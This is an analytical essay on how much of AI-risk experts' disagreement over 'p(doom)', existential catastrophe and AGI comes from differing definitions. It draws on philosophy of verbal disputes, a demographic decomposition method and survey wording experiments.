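# Measuring whether experts mean the same thing by AI risk terms

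## How experts can disagree in words, in substance or in both

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often express their views as the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which many of them call "p(doom)". Published figures range from near zero to near certainty. Much of that range reflects different expectations about the future, but some of it may reflect vocabulary, because experts don't share definitions of "existential catastrophe", "loss of control" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Two people who use these terms differently can give different numbers while expecting the same events.

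An exchange about a 2021 survey shows how the same word can be read in two ways. In May of that year, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, asked people who work on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, either because of too little safety research or because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. When he published the answers on an online forum, a reader asked what "drastically" meant. A future 99.9% as good as the best possible one sounds fine, but if whole galaxies are at stake, the missing 0.1% is enormous in absolute terms. The researcher replied that he had meant a large relative loss, and that losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe.

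The reader doubted that others would see it that way, because some longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) might regard a future that keeps 90% of its possible value as a success. The author answered that it would be both a success, since humanity would have beaten several of the risks it now faces, and an existential catastrophe. Another participant took the term to mean the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, with perhaps 10% or less remaining, and cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that very little of our potential remains in any existential catastrophe. On that reading, a 10% loss would not count as an existential catastrophe. The author then reread the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition he had relied on, and conceded that by 2012 Bostrom's usage was close to Ord's. He still preferred his own usage, because he found it odd to say that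 losing 40% of the future's value would not qualify.

In this part of the exchange, the participants disagreed about how to classify the same imagined future, not about what AI would do. They also discussed whether that disagreement affected anyone's probability. The author had deliberately left the threshold for "drastically" vague, because if a failure with advanced AI nearly always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, the forecast is the same whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. One participant had noticed the ambiguity and decided that it did not matter for his quick forecasts. The reader who raised the question could imagine safety researchers giving either almost identical or widely different answers for thresholds of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and he wanted someone to ask them.

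### What the published probabilities refer to

The best-known estimates are much further apart than any in that discussion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gives 99% for Yampolskiy and "effectively zero" for LeCun, and calls the gap a "massive divergence". Field surveyed 111 AI experts and looked for its causes in their beliefs and their familiarity with safety research, but he did not compare what Yampolskiy and LeCun mean by "doom".

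In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy defines existential risk as "everyone's dead". He lists other bad outcomes separately: mass suffering, a general loss of meaning, and a world in which people live on in safety but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. The 99.99% figure comes from the host. Fridman's introduction describes Yampolskiy's position as near certainty that AGI will eventually destroy human civilization, then defines p(doom) as the probability of AGI killing all humans. Those are different outcomes, since a civilization can end while people survive. When Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and gave no figure. It is therefore unclear whether the 99.99% includes a world in which people survive but decide nothing.

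Axios gives no definition for LeCun, and his remark compares AI with another danger instead of giving a probability. He also took part in a public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on that event, criticizes all four speakers and the moderator for repeatedly arguing about how soon human-level AI would arrive and about the limits of large language models, although the statement under debate concerned neither. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away; his partner Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, did not expect the dangerous kind in the foreseeable future. The commentary gives the example of a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, which anyone would call an existential threat today. A speaker who thinks a "threat" has to be near can reject the statement and still expect the same distant events as someone who accepts it.

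Some estimates fall between these extremes, with similar numbers that refer to different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger and Hinton both specify extinction, and Hubinger also gives a timeframe, but Amodei's phrase could cover many other outcomes. In the same article, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, distinguishes two outcomes. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one without more robust alignment, and says most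 people "could" then die. Someone with his views might report a high p(doom) or a lower one, depending on which outcome the questioner meant.

### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

Written definitions also differ. The participants in the 2021 discussion started from Bostrom's broad definition. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a much narrower one for a study in which a group worried about AI gave a median forecast of 20% and a group of skeptics gave 0.12%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which reports on questions sent to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, uses Bostrom's wording and adds a condition about the role of AI. The last column of the table applies each definition to one test case, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems while billions of people stay alive.

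| Definition | What counts | Permanent loss of human control, billions alive |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development | Counts if the future then falls drastically short of that potential, however many people survive |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human extinction; or, for at least a million years without a break and beginning before 2100, world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below 1 million | Does not count, as long as output also stays above its floor |
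| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | Bostrom's outcomes, if different decisions about AI would have avoided them; explicitly includes survival with a permanent and drastic shortfall | Counts on the same condition as in Bostrom's definition |

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who considers AI takeover a serious possibility, estimated that the institute's definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe from takeover that he foresaw. In his typical scenario, the economy grows enormously under AI control and whoever holds power keeps some humans around, so neither output nor population falls anywhere near the definition's thresholds. He would still call that an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost nearly all of its long-run potential. He also acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are,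 in which AI systems acquire most of the world's resources through lawful work and trade and never kill anyone.

That last point is a difficulty for Bostrom's definition too. It refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which can naturally be read to include AI systems built by humans. Someone who expects such systems to create something of great worth could use Bostrom's exact words and deny that the loss of human control was a catastrophe, while someone who expects them to waste the universe would say it was. The two would disagree about the test case partly because their forecasts differ and partly because their value judgments do.

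Writing a condition down also doesn't ensure that everyone applies it the same way. A reader of the scenario survey described a case in which nobody has built AGI by 2050, a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe, and a well-behaved AGI would have prevented the war. Under the survey's wording, the catastrophe counts as "due to AI" because a different decision about AI would have avoided it. The survey's authors confirmed that they had intended to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have understood the question that way.

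### Writing a definition that a third party could check

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is an operationalization, meaning that it is written as observable conditions that a third party could check. Since nobody will wait a million years to settle a forecast, the figures are useful mainly because they specify which futures every forecaster should include. With Bostrom's "drastic", readers have to decide that for themselves. One proposal in the 2021 discussion was to replace "drastic" with a percentage of the future's value. This would have removed some of the ambiguity, but it would not have produced an operationalization in the strict sense, since no observer can measure how much value the future might have held.

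Making a definition this precise can mean leaving things out. The institute's researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. After interviews with experts, they dropped two parts of it, "unrecoverable dystopia" and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, because they could not find satisfactory conditions for deciding whether either had occurred. Their advisers from the worried camp thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The institute also acknowledges that the definition of "AI takeover" it used elsewhere in the study may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

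Other terms in the debate have the same problem. In the 2024 interview with Fridman, Yampolskiy argued that AGI had already arrived under one older definition, because existing systems were smarter than an average human across common tasks. Those systems fell well short of the definition in Field's survey, which is AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Legal texts such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require developers to assess the danger of "loss of control", yet published definitions of the term differ on many points.

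### Definitional and substantive disagreement

Two people have a definitional disagreement when they give different answers because they apply a term to different outcomes, though they may expect the same things to happen. They have a substantive disagreement when they expect different things to happen, whatever words they use.

Suppose Ana and Ben both see a 5% chance of human extinction, a 15% chance of a permanent loss of control with billions of people still alive, and an 80% chance of outcomes that neither would call a catastrophe. Ana counts only extinction as a catastrophe, so she reports 5%. Ben also counts loss of control, so he reports 20%. The gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from their definitions. Anyone who mistakes it for a difference in forecasts will have them argue about evidence on which they already agree.

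If Ana instead puts extinction at 20%, while the definitions and Ben's estimates (5% for extinction and 15% for loss of control) stay the same, both report 20%. Someone who takes the equal numbers for agreement will miss that Ana thinks extinction is four times as likely as Ben does, which could matter a great deal when they discuss what to prevent. Readers could make the same mistake with Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25%. If Amodei's figure includes bad outcomes that people survive, his probability of extinction is lower than 25%, but we can't tell from the published quotation how much lower.

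Most real gaps probably mix differences in wording and substance, and it takes a calculation to say how much each contributes. The gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun is so large that wording alone could hardly explain it. LeCun would have to consider almost certain some outcome that Yampolskiy counts as doom and he does not, such as the human zoo, and neither Axios nor Field reports him saying anything like that. Their disagreement is therefore very likely mostly substantive. Nobody can work out the size of any definitional part from these statements, because they do not give both men's probabilities for the same list of outcomes.

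Giving everyone the same definition removes one possible cause of disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, both groups forecast the same written outcome, so different definitions cannot explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%, provided that participants kept to the text. The study does not show how far apart the same people would have been if each had used the term in their own way. To measure how much definitions contribute to disagreement, researchers need a comparison in which the definition varies.

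The spread in experts' answers to a question can be measured as the gap between two people or groups, or as the variance across many. Four kinds of evidence can help show how much of that spread comes from differing definitions. Survey researchers can vary the wording of a question and see whether the answers change. They can also set a classification task, in which experts read short descriptions of imagined outcomes, or of real systems and incidents, and decide whether a term applies to each. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study under agreed rules, often with a moderator, and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. Finally, in a restatement test, one person must state another's definition or position in a way the other accepts.

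## How to define and calculate the share of a disagreement that comes from definitions

Before measuring how much of a disagreement comes from definitions, a researcher needs a way to tell whether any of it does. Philosophers study this problem under the name "verbal disputes". In the typical case, according to David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes*, two parties agree on the relevant facts about a subject and disagree only about the language for describing it. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being first in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The onlookers have nothing left to argue about once they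 separate these meanings.

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as on the sentence. "AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe" can start a verbal dispute between two people who expect the same future, and a substantive one between people who expect different futures. Chalmers also recognizes partly verbal disputes, in which people mean different things by a sentence and also disagree about the facts.

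### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes a practical test called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about in other words. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which means roughly that reasonable people who settled the new question would also settle the old one. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to disagree about once they give up the word "planet", but those who argue over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can give up "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck.

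Suppose two experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 1%. They stop using "existential catastrophe" and near-synonyms such as "doom", and instead estimate how likely it is that all humans die and how likely it is that people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. If their answers to these and all similar questions match, the original disagreement was entirely about definitions. If they also disagree about extinction, at least part of it was substantive. If they find that they understand "control" differently, they stop using that word too and ask, for example, whether people could still switch the systems off.

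Chalmers excludes leftover disagreements about how a term should be used. For example, the experts might disagree about whether researchers ought to follow Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Settling that question would settle their dispute, but only because they would then agree on how to use the phrase, so this disagreement doesn't show that they disagree about anything else.

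For arguments about what something is, he suggests a variant called the subscript gambit, which replaces the disputed word with one new term for each proposed definition. For example, "existential catastrophe₁" could stand for extinction and "existential catastrophe₂" for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and each expert would give a probability for both. The experts might then find a real disagreement that the single phrase had hidden, about whether governments should work hardest to prevent the first or the second.

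The method has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people who gave it up could no longer state their moral disagreements, though they would still have them. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in a language as rich as English, but Bostrom's definition comes close to one because applying it requires a value judgment. If two people agree on everything that AI systems will do but not on whether that future is worth having, giving up the phrase "existential catastrophe" wouldn't remove their moral disagreement. Chalmers would not call that disagreement verbal, but it is still definitional in the sense of the previous section. Any figure for the definitional share therefore includes differences in values as well as vocabulary, unless researchers also ask experts why they classified an outcome as they did.

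### Interpreting both sides charitably

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, proposes a different test. A dispute is verbal when each side is right in the language of an imagined community whose members all talk as that side does. His example is an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community of English speakers talked as she does, an interpreter who took their word "cup" in its ordinary sense would have to suppose that they all keep making the same inexplicable mistake about objects in plain view. Under the principle of charity, which many philosophers of language accept, the interpreter should prefer a reading that makes people's shared statements true or at least reasonable. In that community, then, "cup" covers glasses, and the acquaintance's sentence is true.

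Everyone in one community might call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, while everyone in another uses the phrase only for extinction. An interpreter who took the phrase to mean extinction in both communities would have to conclude that the first believes humanity has died out in a world with billions of living people. It is more charitable to interpret the first community as using the phrase more broadly. Both communities are then right, and their dispute over whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is verbal.

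Most disputes don't allow such an interpretation. Hirsch describes a friend who claims that a ball thrown into the air lands at a much greater speed than it started with. The friend and a community of people like him would take this back after seeing a few experiments, so the interpreter should conclude that they are wrong about physics. Hirsch calls this "charity to retraction". An expert who says that advanced AI will stay under human control would presumably take it back if the systems escaped control. His dispute with someone who expects them to escape is therefore about the world.

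The test can mislead when the answers are probabilities. If one expert gives a 20% chance of extinction or disempowerment and another gives a 1% chance of extinction alone, their answers are compatible. An interpreter who saw only these answers could find both experts right in their own languages and call the dispute verbal, even if one thinks extinction is five times as likely as the other does. Detecting that difference requires asking both experts about each outcome separately.

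Chalmers raises another problem for Hirsch's test. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed to be true. Only one says she lied, because he takes "lie" to cover any false statement, though he would withdraw this after thinking about it. Hirsch's test seems to classify the dispute as substantive, since imagining a whole community of such people wouldn't change what any of them means by "lie". But Chalmers counts it as verbal because the two agree on everything Sue did. Experts who have never thought hard about exactly what counts as an "existential catastrophe" could easily be in the same position. The method of elimination suits them better because it doesn't require anyone to establish what the phrase means first.

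### Why people may still want to argue about the word

A verbal dispute can matter a great deal. Chalmers mentions the law, where a decision about what counts as "murder" affects people's lives, and politics, where calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" changes attitudes towards it. The definition of "loss of control" also has practical consequences now that the term appears in legal texts on AI.

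Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by their words. In an example they take from the philosopher R. M. Hare, a missionary and the cannibals on an island both use "good" as a term of praise, but the missionary applies it to the meek and the cannibals to those who collect the most scalps. Hare thought they clearly disagreed and concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject that inference. They think each side may be tacitly arguing for how the word should be used, which they call metalinguistic negotiation.

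An expert who insists that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe may be urging colleagues to treat it as seriously as extinction. If a survey gave all the experts the same definition, their estimates might move closer together, but the experts would still disagree about how seriously to take disempowerment.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that negotiating how to use a term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, two experts could agree on a usage for a joint paper and still disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. Whichever view is right, researchers who want to understand the part of a disagreement that comes from definitions should ask experts how bad they consider each outcome as well as whether the term applies to it.

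Some disputes over words may never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, was interested in concepts for which nobody can assume that people agree on how to use the terms. People normally do assume this when they dispute, for example, whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies Gallie's idea to AGI. The paper reads Gallie as saying that competent people go on disputing how to apply certain concepts because the concepts combine description with appraisal, and evidence can't settle the appraisal.

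Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in the concept of intelligence, leaves open whether it has all of them, and predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself end the dispute over AGI. In 2023, for example, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence. Aguilera Briones also examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the families of definitions compared, the claim held only under the one based on task performance, though Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone.

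Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also combines description with appraisal. If Gallie's account fits it, researchers have to choose a reference definition and tell readers which one, because they can't wait for the field to find the correct definition and then count every departure from it as an error.

### Whether a clairvoyant could answer the question

Researchers can write a precise question even if people never agree on what a term should mean. Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, check their questions with the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but makes no judgments of her own, and ask whether she could answer the question exactly as written. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, says the test is meant to ensure that people know what they are discussing, whatever they claim about it.

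"Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" fails the test. If the clairvoyant foresees people living comfortably under the rule of AI systems for thousands of years, she can't answer until someone tells her whether that counts as a drastic loss of potential. She also needs a deadline and a rule for how large a part AI has to play. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition does much better, because the clairvoyant can check its thresholds for population and economic output. But she might still ask who counts as human after a few hundred thousand years, or how to convert prices that far in the future into 2022 dollars.

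The clarity test helps show whether a question is unclear, but to fix the question, a researcher also needs to know why it is unclear. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates epistemic uncertainty, which concerns facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which concerns language, and distinguishes five kinds of linguistic uncertainty. The table illustrates each kind with an example from the debate about AI risk.

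| Kind | What causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A term has borderline cases | How large a loss is "drastic"? |
| Ambiguity | A word has several meanings | "Doom" can mean extinction or the end of civilization |
| Context dependence | The meaning changes with a setting that nobody has stated | "Loss of control" over one program in a laboratory, or over the world's AI systems |
| Underspecificity | A statement is too general | "A 10% risk from AI", with no deadline |
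| Indeterminacy of theoretical terms | Past usage doesn't settle how to apply a term to new discoveries | Whether "general intelligence" fits a system with abilities unlike any human's |

The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Adding a deadline fixes an underspecified question, but it doesn't make "drastic" less vague. Researchers in other fields also tend to neglect linguistic uncertainty. In *Treatment of uncertainty in conservation under climate change*, Kujala, Burgman and Moilanen (2013) found that the scientific literature on climate change addressed uncertainty about facts much more often than uncertainty about language.

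### Splitting a gap into two parts

None of these tests measures how much of a gap comes from definitions. To calculate that, start with a list of scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover every possible future. An expert gives each scenario s a probability, p(s), and says whether the term applies to it. Write c(s) = 1 if the expert counts the scenario and c(s) = 0 if not. The expert's probability for the term is then the total probability of the scenarios that he or she counts:

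P = Σ p(s) × c(s)

For two experts, A and B, the gap between their answers splits into two sums:

P(A) − P(B) = Σ (pA − pB) × c̄ + Σ p̄ × (cA − cB)

Here c̄ is the average of the two experts' classifications of a scenario, and p̄ is the average of their probabilities for it. The first sum is the substantive part, which is zero if both experts give every scenario the same probability. The second is the definitional part, which is zero if they classify every scenario the same way. The two parts add up to the gap because, when the brackets are multiplied out, the mixed terms cancel and leave pA × cA − pB × cB for each scenario.

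The method comes from demography, where Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to explain why two populations have different death rates in 1955. One population may have more old people, or its members may die at higher rates at any given age. Kitagawa multiplied the difference in age composition by the average of the two populations' death rates, and the difference in death rates by the average of their age compositions (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). The version for experts replaces age composition with scenario probabilities, and death rates with classifications.

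Suppose A gives extinction a probability of 5% and permanent disempowerment 15%. A counts both as existential catastrophes, and so reports a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. B gives them 1% and 9% but counts only extinction, and so reports 1%. Neither counts any other scenario. The last two columns of the table are in percentage points.

| Scenario | A's probability | B's probability | Who counts it | Substantive part | Definitional part |
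|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 1% | Both | (5 − 1) × 1 = 4 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 15% | 9% | A only | (15 − 9) × 0.5 = 3 | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 12 |

Of the 19-point gap, 7 points are substantive and 12 are definitional, which makes the definitional share about 63%.

That figure depends on taking averages. If researchers apply A's definition to both experts, A's estimate stays at 20% and B's rises to 10%. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 10, so the definitional part is 9 points, or 47% of the original gap. If they apply B's definition instead, A's estimate falls to 5% and B's stays at 1%. The gap shrinks to 4 points, so the definitional part is 15 points, or 79%.

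The results differ because A gives disempowerment 6 points more than B does. Under A's definition, both experts count disempowerment, so this difference remains between their forecasts. Under B's definition, neither expert counts it, so the difference disappears from their answers. Kitagawa also had a three-part version of her method that reports such a difference separately, as an interaction. With B as the starting point, the gap consists of 4 substantive points, 9 definitional points and 6 points of interaction. The averaged formula adds half of the interaction to the substantive part and half to the definitional part.

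Researchers who want to know what would happen if everyone adopted a particular definition should impose it. If they have no reason to prefer one, they can use the averages and report the other two results as a range. A definition that neither expert uses can give a result well outside that range. Suppose the list also includes a permanent human dictatorship kept in power by AI. Neither expert had counted this outcome, but A gives it a 10% chance and B gives it 40%. Under a definition that includes it, A's estimate is 30% and B's is 50%, so B becomes the more pessimistic.

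The formula also doesn't show what causes a difference in definitions. B may have chosen a narrow definition because she considers extinction the only outcome worth worrying about, or she may have picked it up from colleagues, and the result would be the same. Economists use a related method to study gaps between groups, such as differences in pay. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies this method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the method assumes no causal order among the variables.

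### Equal answers and wider spreads

Chalmers uses the term "verbal agreement" for cases like Ana and Ben's in the previous section, where both reported 20% but disagreed about extinction. Such cases arise when the substantive and definitional parts of the formula cancel. Suppose that A gives extinction 2% and disempowerment 8% and counts both, while B gives each of them 10% and counts only extinction. Both report 10%. The substantive part is −9 points, because B considers both outcomes likelier than A does, and the definitional part is +9 points, because A counts more outcomes.

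Giving these experts the same definition makes their answers diverge. Under A's definition, A reports 10% and B reports 20%. Under B's, they report 2% and 10% respectively. A survey that replaced a vague term with a precise one could therefore find a wider spread of answers than before, even if all respondents understood the new wording as intended.

The example also shows why a percentage can mislead. When the gap is zero, the definitional share is undefined. If A raises its estimate of extinction from 2% to 4%, A's answer becomes 12% and the gap is 2 percentage points, made up of −7 substantive points and +9 definitional points. The definitional share is then 450%. Reporting the two parts in percentage points is clearer when they have opposite signs.

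With many experts, researchers can recalculate everyone's answer under one reference definition and see how much the variance falls. Call an expert's recalculated answer U, and let D be the amount that the expert's own definition adds to it or takes away from it. The answer that the expert originally reported is U + D, so:

variance of reported answers = variance of U + variance of D + 2 × covariance of U and D

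Adopting the reference definition removes the last two terms. Suppose the reference definition is broad. If the experts who consider bad outcomes most likely tend to use a broad definition, as A does in the first example, the covariance is positive and the spread narrows. If those experts tend to use a narrow definition, the covariance is negative and the spread may widen. Researchers can't tell from the reported answers alone whether the spread will narrow or widen.

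### What a study has to collect

To compute a definitional share, a study must collect each expert's probability for every scenario on a common list and their judgment of whether the term applies to each scenario. A forecast under one fixed definition gives only partial information about the probabilities, and a classification task gives only the judgments.

The study also has to keep each person's two sets of answers together, because simple group averages of experts' answers can mislead. Kitagawa's method works with group proportions and rates, so it doesn't require individual records, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note. But suppose that in a group of two, one expert gives disempowerment a 20% probability and counts it, while the other gives it 0% and doesn't. Disempowerment contributes an average of 10 points to their answers. Multiplying the group's mean probability of 10% by the half of its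 members who count the scenario would give only 5. Medians for separate scenarios also need not add up to the median for the whole, so researchers couldn't apply the formula directly to medians such as the Forecasting Research Institute's 20% and 0.12%.

The list of scenarios also has to be detailed enough. For example, the experts who reported 20% and 1% might both count disempowerment if people lived in misery, but not if they lived well. A expects misery and B expects comfort. If the list has a single entry for disempowerment, A says that the term applies and B says that it doesn't, so the formula attributes 12 points to definitions. If the list has two entries, A gives 15% to the miserable version and 0% to the comfortable one, while B gives them 0% and 9%. They then classify every scenario the same way, so all 19 points are substantive. Similarly, if one expert is thinking only of this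 century and another of all time, the list needs separate entries for extinction before and after 2100.

Finally, the study should ask each expert directly for the probability of an existential catastrophe, preferably before showing the list. If someone answers 20% but the scenarios he later counts add up to 12%, the formula can't explain the other 8 points. He may have had an outcome in mind that the list omits, or used the term more loosely when he first answered.

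## Surveys that change the wording of the question

Survey researchers can vary a definition in two ways. They can randomly assign respondents to groups and give each group a different wording. The groups' expectations then differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording. Researchers can also give the same people both wordings and see how each person's answer changes. The first design keeps people from adjusting one answer to fit another, but it only allows comparisons between groups. Most of the evidence about AI comes from surveys that use the first design.

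### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two questions from the survey about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about tasks and used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), while the other was about occupations and used "full automation of labor" (FAOL). Each respondent received only one of the two questions, assigned at random.

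| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | All occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Instructions in both versions | Ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service; "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
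| Only in this version | Assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | First give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and one occupation likely to be among the last |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the 50% dates is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job that way too, so FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does, or very soon after. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. To the extent that both terms refer to the same event, the researchers consider the gap a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when a question presents the same thing differently.

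Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list more possible causes. Some respondents may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work. Others may have thought that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, although the instructions were to ignore adoption. Either reading would be a difference in definition, because these respondents would be predicting the date of a different event from the one described in the question.

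The remaining explanations don't depend on what the terms mean. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, so someone in the FAOL group who expects a world war could have given a later date for that reason alone. The FAOL group had also just answered several questions about surgeons, truck drivers and the last jobs to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder.

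There is some evidence that people take FAOL to include adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's instructions ruled out deployment. If specialists who write about the survey read the term that way, some of the researchers who filled it in probably did too. But nobody asked them, so we can't tell how many years of the gap this accounts for.

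### How solid the 69 years are

The two dates also depend on how AI Impacts processed the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

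These choices matter especially for FAOL. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than 50 years ahead. The 50% date for FAOL was 93 years ahead, so these respondents' curves had to be extrapolated well beyond the years they were asked about. Averaging also gives a minority a lot of influence. If a fifth of respondents thought that full automation would never happen, the other four fifths would need an average probability of 62.5% before the combined curve reached 50%. A small group with an unusually demanding idea of FAOL could therefore delay the 50% date by decades.

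In another experiment in the same survey, half of the respondents got fixed years and the other half got fixed probabilities. The second group had to say how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, but the group with fixed years gave it a 50% chance after 34 years and the group with fixed probabilities after 17. The wording of a question can therefore shift answers by 17 years even when people take HLMI to mean the same thing, and some of the 69 years may have a similar origin.

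The gap has appeared in every wave. The newest wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
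|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio reports that the authors still find the size of the gap unclear and think different definitions and ways of asking may explain part of it. The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but this doesn't tell us much about the cause, since different causes could have narrowed it. If respondents include adoption in FAOL, they may now expect companies to adopt AI faster. If the list of occupations makes automation seem hard, it may seem less hard after two more years of progress.

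### Three questions about extinction

The 2023 survey also included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, which differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. The table combines the statistics from Grace and colleagues' preprint with the shares in the later article. The interquartile range is the difference between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the list, sorted from lowest to highest.

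| Cause in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Interquartile range | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 19 points | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 29 points | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 19.9 points | 14.4% | 41% |

The median doubles from 5% to 10% when the question mentions a loss of control, but the means differ by only 3.2 points. The doubling may overstate the effect because many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group gives at least 10%. The difference in means is still unlikely to be pure chance, since it is about 2.7 times its standard error. The medians in the smaller 2022 survey were also 5% and 10%.

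The direction of the effect is also odd. A catastrophe caused by failure to control AI systems is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so the second question describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower answer. Differing definitions could explain the higher answer only if many respondents read "AI advances" as excluding a loss of control, which seems unlikely. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

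These differences are small compared with the disagreement among people who read the same wording. The medians differ by at most 5 points, while the interquartile ranges are 19 to 29 points wide. The preprint's means and standard deviations imply that the choice among the three wordings accounts for about 0.6% of the variance in the answers.

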